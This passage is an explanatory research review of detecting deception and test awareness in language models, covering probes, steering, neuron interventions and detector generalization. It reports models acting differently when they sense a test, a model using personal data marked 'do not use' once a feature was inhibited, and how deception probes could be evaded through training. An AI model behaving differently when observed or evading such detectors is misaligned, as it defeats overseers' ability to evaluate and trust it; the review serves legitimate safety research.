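Deception may be rare, like the causal pairs of transistors in the chip, in which case most of a probe's alarms would be false. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 95 percent of deceptive responses and 1 percent of honest ones, only about 9 percent of the flagged responses would be deceptive.

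These figures also depend on which responses the researchers label as deceptive, and they can't decide that from factual accuracy alone. If a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia and says "Canberra" to mislead someone, its statement is true but its intent is deceptive. Richard Ren and colleagues address this in the MASK benchmark by first recording what a model says without pressure and then pressing it to say something else. This works if the first answer reveals what the model believes. But a model may give different answers in different contexts without trying to mislead anyone, and a model that lies consistently would pass.

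Many researchers tell a model to lie, or give it a role in which it lies, so that they know which statements are lies. A probe trained on these examples might detect role-play rather than lying. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a similar problem with a learned feature labeled "fraud/deception", which was active during role-play. Another feature, labeled "holding back true thoughts", was active when the model left something out after a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the model's instructions.

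In 2025 Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate a detector of strategic deception, because they can't confidently label enough cases as deceptive or honest. A detector's high accuracy on lies that a model was instructed to tell doesn't show that the same information is involved when a model deceives someone without instructions.

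### Internal representations of being tested

In at least one respect, test awareness is easier to label, because researchers know which prompts come from tests. Heidari and colleagues built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation. They tried it on benchmark questions and real users' conversations in six models with published weights. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a real conversation as more like real use than a benchmark question at least 70 percent of the time.

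The models rarely mentioned being tested, with no sign of it in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers. The probe's score for a prompt poorly predicted which answers did mention it. The rank correlation never reached 0.19, and in four of the six models the best correlation was lower than that for random directions. The correlations were low partly because such mentions were rare. In Qwen3-32B, about 95 percent of the answers scored zero for test awareness, so even a probe that ranked all the prompts perfectly would have reached a correlation of only about 0.39.

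The probe's accuracy also depended on which activations it used. In most layers of the largest model, the probe was close to chance when it used the activations at the last word of the prompt. When it used the average over the whole prompt, it could separate the two kinds of prompts in the middle layers. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary conversations in topic, style and length, so the probe may partly detect these differences.

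Heidari and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the activations of four models, and the models more often mentioned being tested. On a scale from 0 to 3, the largest average increases ranged from about 0.2 to 1.5 in the models with clear results. So whatever the direction represents can affect whether a model mentions a test. The experiment doesn't show whether it also affects how safely the model behaves.

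Anthropic measured this in a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports that researchers inhibited features related to test awareness while an automated auditor tried to elicit misbehavior. In one scenario, the model could do better on a task by using personal data marked "do not use". It normally refused, but when researchers inhibited a feature labeled "fake or suspicious content", it used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy.

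Across the experiments, the model tended to misbehave more in settings where it mentioned tests less, although the trend was noisy. It did not misbehave more often than the earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 in any of the experiments. The effect was real but small, at least for the features and scenarios that Anthropic tried.

The researchers also checked whether the features predict behavior when nobody changes them. They used 1,000 responses to 100 prompts that gave an earlier version of the model an opportunity to misbehave. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished good behavior from bad only slightly better than chance. The features explained a small part of the variation in behavior, even though inhibiting them could change what the model did.

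Anthropic says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism. Recognizing a test might lead the model to behave strategically, or it might just remind the model of its ethical principles. Weakening a feature for "fake or suspicious content" might also make a model less cautious in general, including in suspicious situations that aren't tests.

Other evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites evidence from Nayan and colleagues that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models and that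 its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the company has so far found "only modest behavioral effects".

How often a model mentions tests is also a poor measure of how well it can recognize them. The UK AI Security Institute found that when models could reason before answering, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 17.1 percent of the institute's scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 percent. But when the institute asked the models to distinguish tests from real use, Opus 4.5 was 2 to 3 percent more accurate than Sonnet 4.5.

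Tim Hua and colleagues checked whether steering works on a model they had trained to add type hints, which are optional notes in computer code, more often when it classified its situation as a test. They took a direction for test awareness from the model before this training and subtracted it from the trained model's activations. The trained model then wrote code more as it would for real users, even when the prompt clearly signaled a test. This shows that steering can work when the test-dependent behavior is known, but not that when steering changes some other behavior, such as refusal, it does so by changing test awareness.

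### One claim about refusals, step by step

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on whether a model refuses some harmful requests because it believes it is being tested. The evidence comes mainly from QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

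The researchers looked for an explanation of test awareness in individual neurons. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between sentences in a model's reasoning that mentioned being tested and the other sentences. Then they fixed the top neurons at their average activation in the other sentences. Across several models and benchmarks, fixing 5,000 neurons reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test from between 12.6 and 51.8 percent to at most 1.4 percent. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. This supports using neurons to explain what the models write about tests. It is less clear that neurons are the right way to explain unstated awareness, since the researchers selected them using sentences that mentioned tests.

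Fixing 30,000 of these neurons reduced refusals from 56.5 to 46.4 percent on questions where the model's reasoning didn't mention a test before or after the intervention. Fixing random neurons reduced refusals only to 54.5 percent. The neurons therefore affect whether the model refuses even when its reasoning doesn't mention being tested.

The neurons' causal role is harder to establish. Fixing them could reduce refusals because the reasoning no longer mentions a test, because the model's unstated awareness is weaker, or because the neurons contribute directly to refusal. To separate these possibilities, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but canceled any change along a direction in the model's activations known to promote refusal. For example, if the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the intervention changes a layer's output by (−3, 2), the modified version changes it by only (0,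 2). Refusals partly recovered, while mentions of tests stayed rare.

| Possible reason for the fall in refusals | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| The reasoning no longer mentions a test | 4–10% |
| The neurons contribute less to the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Other internal changes, including weaker unstated awareness | 39–47% |

The first share is small and could be zero. It can come only from responses that would otherwise have mentioned a test, so its size partly depends on how common those were. The last share is an upper limit for unstated awareness because it also includes every other internal change. The researchers also used a probe to check whether fixing the neurons weakens unstated awareness. Before the model began to reason, fixing 30,000 of them lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07, more than half as much.

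Even the share that passes through the refusal direction doesn't settle whether the model refuses partly because it recognizes a test. Suppose a neuron promotes both refusals and mentions of tests. It might be active because a prompt looks like a test, in which case the model does refuse partly for that reason. Or it might be active because a request looks dangerous, as requests in safety tests often do. Holding the neuron's activity fixed would reduce refusals and mentions of tests in both cases.

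An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by presenting the same harmful request with and without signs of a test. If the neurons respond to those signs, their activations should differ between the two prompts, and swapping the activations should reverse any difference in refusals that the neurons cause. If they respond to danger, the activations should be nearly the same. The evidence so far shows that the neurons affect refusal, but not which explanation is correct.

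Researchers have therefore only begun to work out how the parts are organized. They know that some of the neurons' output reaches the refusal direction, but they haven't traced how signs of a test in a prompt activate the neurons, or how later layers combine the neurons' output with information about the request.

The evidence for invariance is that neurons the researchers found with one benchmark also controlled mentions of tests on other benchmarks. The same method worked on three versions of the OLMo 3 model from different stages of training. But the detailed analysis of refusals covers only QwQ-32B, and the researchers list the limited range of models among the study's weaknesses.

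The uncertainty about the neurons' role matters for safety tests, where a developer might suppress test awareness to see how a model would behave in real use. If the intervention also weakens refusal directly, the model will appear less safe than it is. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend preserving the refusal component when suppressing awareness.

### Whether a detector needs a mechanism

A company may not need to know how a model deceives people if it has a detector that reliably flags the deception. Doctors used fever to detect infections long before they knew what caused either. For a fixed model and a known range of uses, a company could measure how often the detector is right on confirmed cases and repeat the measurement after every update. Waiting until the mechanism is fully understood could leave users without a useful safeguard for years.

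This argument assumes that the confirmed cases resemble those the detector will encounter. Researchers have many confirmed cases of planted goals and instructed lies, but very few of deception that arises without instructions, and they can't label deception they fail to detect.

Further training can also make a tool less useful. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, internal tools helped an agent audit document-trained models that had weaker training against confession, but hurt when that training was stronger. This result reflects how well the agent used the tools, not the accuracy of a fixed probe, but it shows why success on one version of a model may not carry over to another. If developers penalized a model whenever a deception probe flagged it, the model could learn to be honest or to deceive in a way the probe doesn't detect.

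In the OLMo 3 models, Heidari and colleagues found almost the same direction for test awareness at three successive stages of post-training. The direction in the model before these stages was less similar. A probe trained after the first stage might therefore keep working through the later ones, but separately trained models are less likely to have such similar directions.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which parts of different models might correspond. They might perform the same function, occupy similar positions, develop at the same point in training, interact with other parts in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights. Trott tested two of these on attention heads that focus on the preceding word, using models of four sizes, each trained several times from different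 random starting points. The heads usually appeared at about the same time, after roughly two billion words and word fragments of training, but their positions varied more. Researchers using a detector that reads one particular head may therefore need to find the corresponding head again in each new model, even if every model has a head with the same function.

A mechanism isn't guaranteed to carry over to another model either, but even partial knowledge of one can suggest where a detector might fail. The neurons that Feng and colleagues found are linked to both test awareness and refusal, so anyone using them to detect test awareness would know to try harmless questions that look like tests and dangerous requests that look like ordinary use. A detector that works only when danger and signs of a test occur together would fail on one or both.
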